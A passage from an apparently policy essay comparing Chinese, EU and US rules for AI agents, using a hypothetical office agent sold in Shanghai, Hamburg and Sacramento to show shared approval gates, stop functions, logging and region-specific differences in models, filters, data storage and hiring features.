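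This distrust matters less for open models, because any government can download and test them without the developer's cooperation. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so American and European testers can examine them more easily than Chinese testers can examine closed American models.

On balance, the case for shared norms is convincing for approval gates, stop functions and limited permissions, but weak for model testing and liability. Governments could make progress on the first three without settling their dispute over chips.

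### One office agent in three markets

Suppose a company in Singapore sells customers in Shanghai, Hamburg and Sacramento an agent that reads email, arranges meetings, drafts price quotations and pays invoices. Chinese, EU and US rules do not currently require a private company to appoint an overseer for ordinary office work, but all three customers want to avoid paying false invoices.

The vendor could build the same core for everyone. The agent could access the mailbox and calendar but would have no administrator rights. A control outside the model would hold payments, deletions and promises to outsiders for approval, except for small payments within a daily limit. Each copy of the agent would have its own login, linked to a named department. The log would show what the approver saw and decided, and its payment entries would come from the bank. Pausing the agent would save a list of unfinished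 steps, while shutting it down would cancel its logins.

This core would also prepare the vendor for China's proposed mandatory standard, which, according to SESEC, covers identity, permissions, tool use, human intervention in high-risk operations, logs and emergency shutdown. Another proposed Chinese standard, on how agents process data, would require two people to verify some high-impact operations, for example in critical infrastructure. The vendor should therefore let customers add a second approver, which would also suit a Hamburg company that wants two signatures on large payments.

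Other parts must differ.

| Part of the product | Shanghai | Hamburg | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chinese, and filed with the authorities if the service is public | Any suitable model | Any suitable model |
| Content filters | Must follow Chinese political limits | No equivalent limits | No equivalent limits |
| Agent identity | Own login, plus a national code if it becomes mandatory | Own login | Own login |
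| Log storage | In China | In the EU, or abroad with legal safeguards | Usually in the US |
| Screening of job applicants | Applicants can refuse a solely automated decision | Switched off, or ready for the high-risk rules by December 2027 | Employer keeps the data for four years under California's rules |
| Contract terms | Civil Code limits on exclusions | EU and German law | California law |

The model is the biggest difference. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so the vendor would probably need a Chinese supplier there, as Samsung did when it used Baidu's model in phones sold in China. A different model can respond very differently from the original when someone interrupts it, so the vendor has to repeat its behavioural tests for the Shanghai version.

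Mistakes are easiest to make with the screening of job applicants. A manager in Hamburg might forward fifty applications to the agent and ask for the best five. If every version of the product includes this feature and the vendor advertises it, the whole product could become a high-risk system in the EU. Switching the feature off in Hamburg is cheaper than meeting the rules for high-risk systems, unless recruitment is one reason customers buy the agent.

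The vendor can give all three customers the same test of the approval gate and the stop function. A script would attempt 200 payments without an approval code, try to delete the log, and stop the agent halfway through a task. Every payment should fail, the log should remain intact, and nothing should still be running after the stop. The Sacramento customer's own staff could run the script in an afternoon, so they wouldn't have to trust a laboratory in Shanghai.
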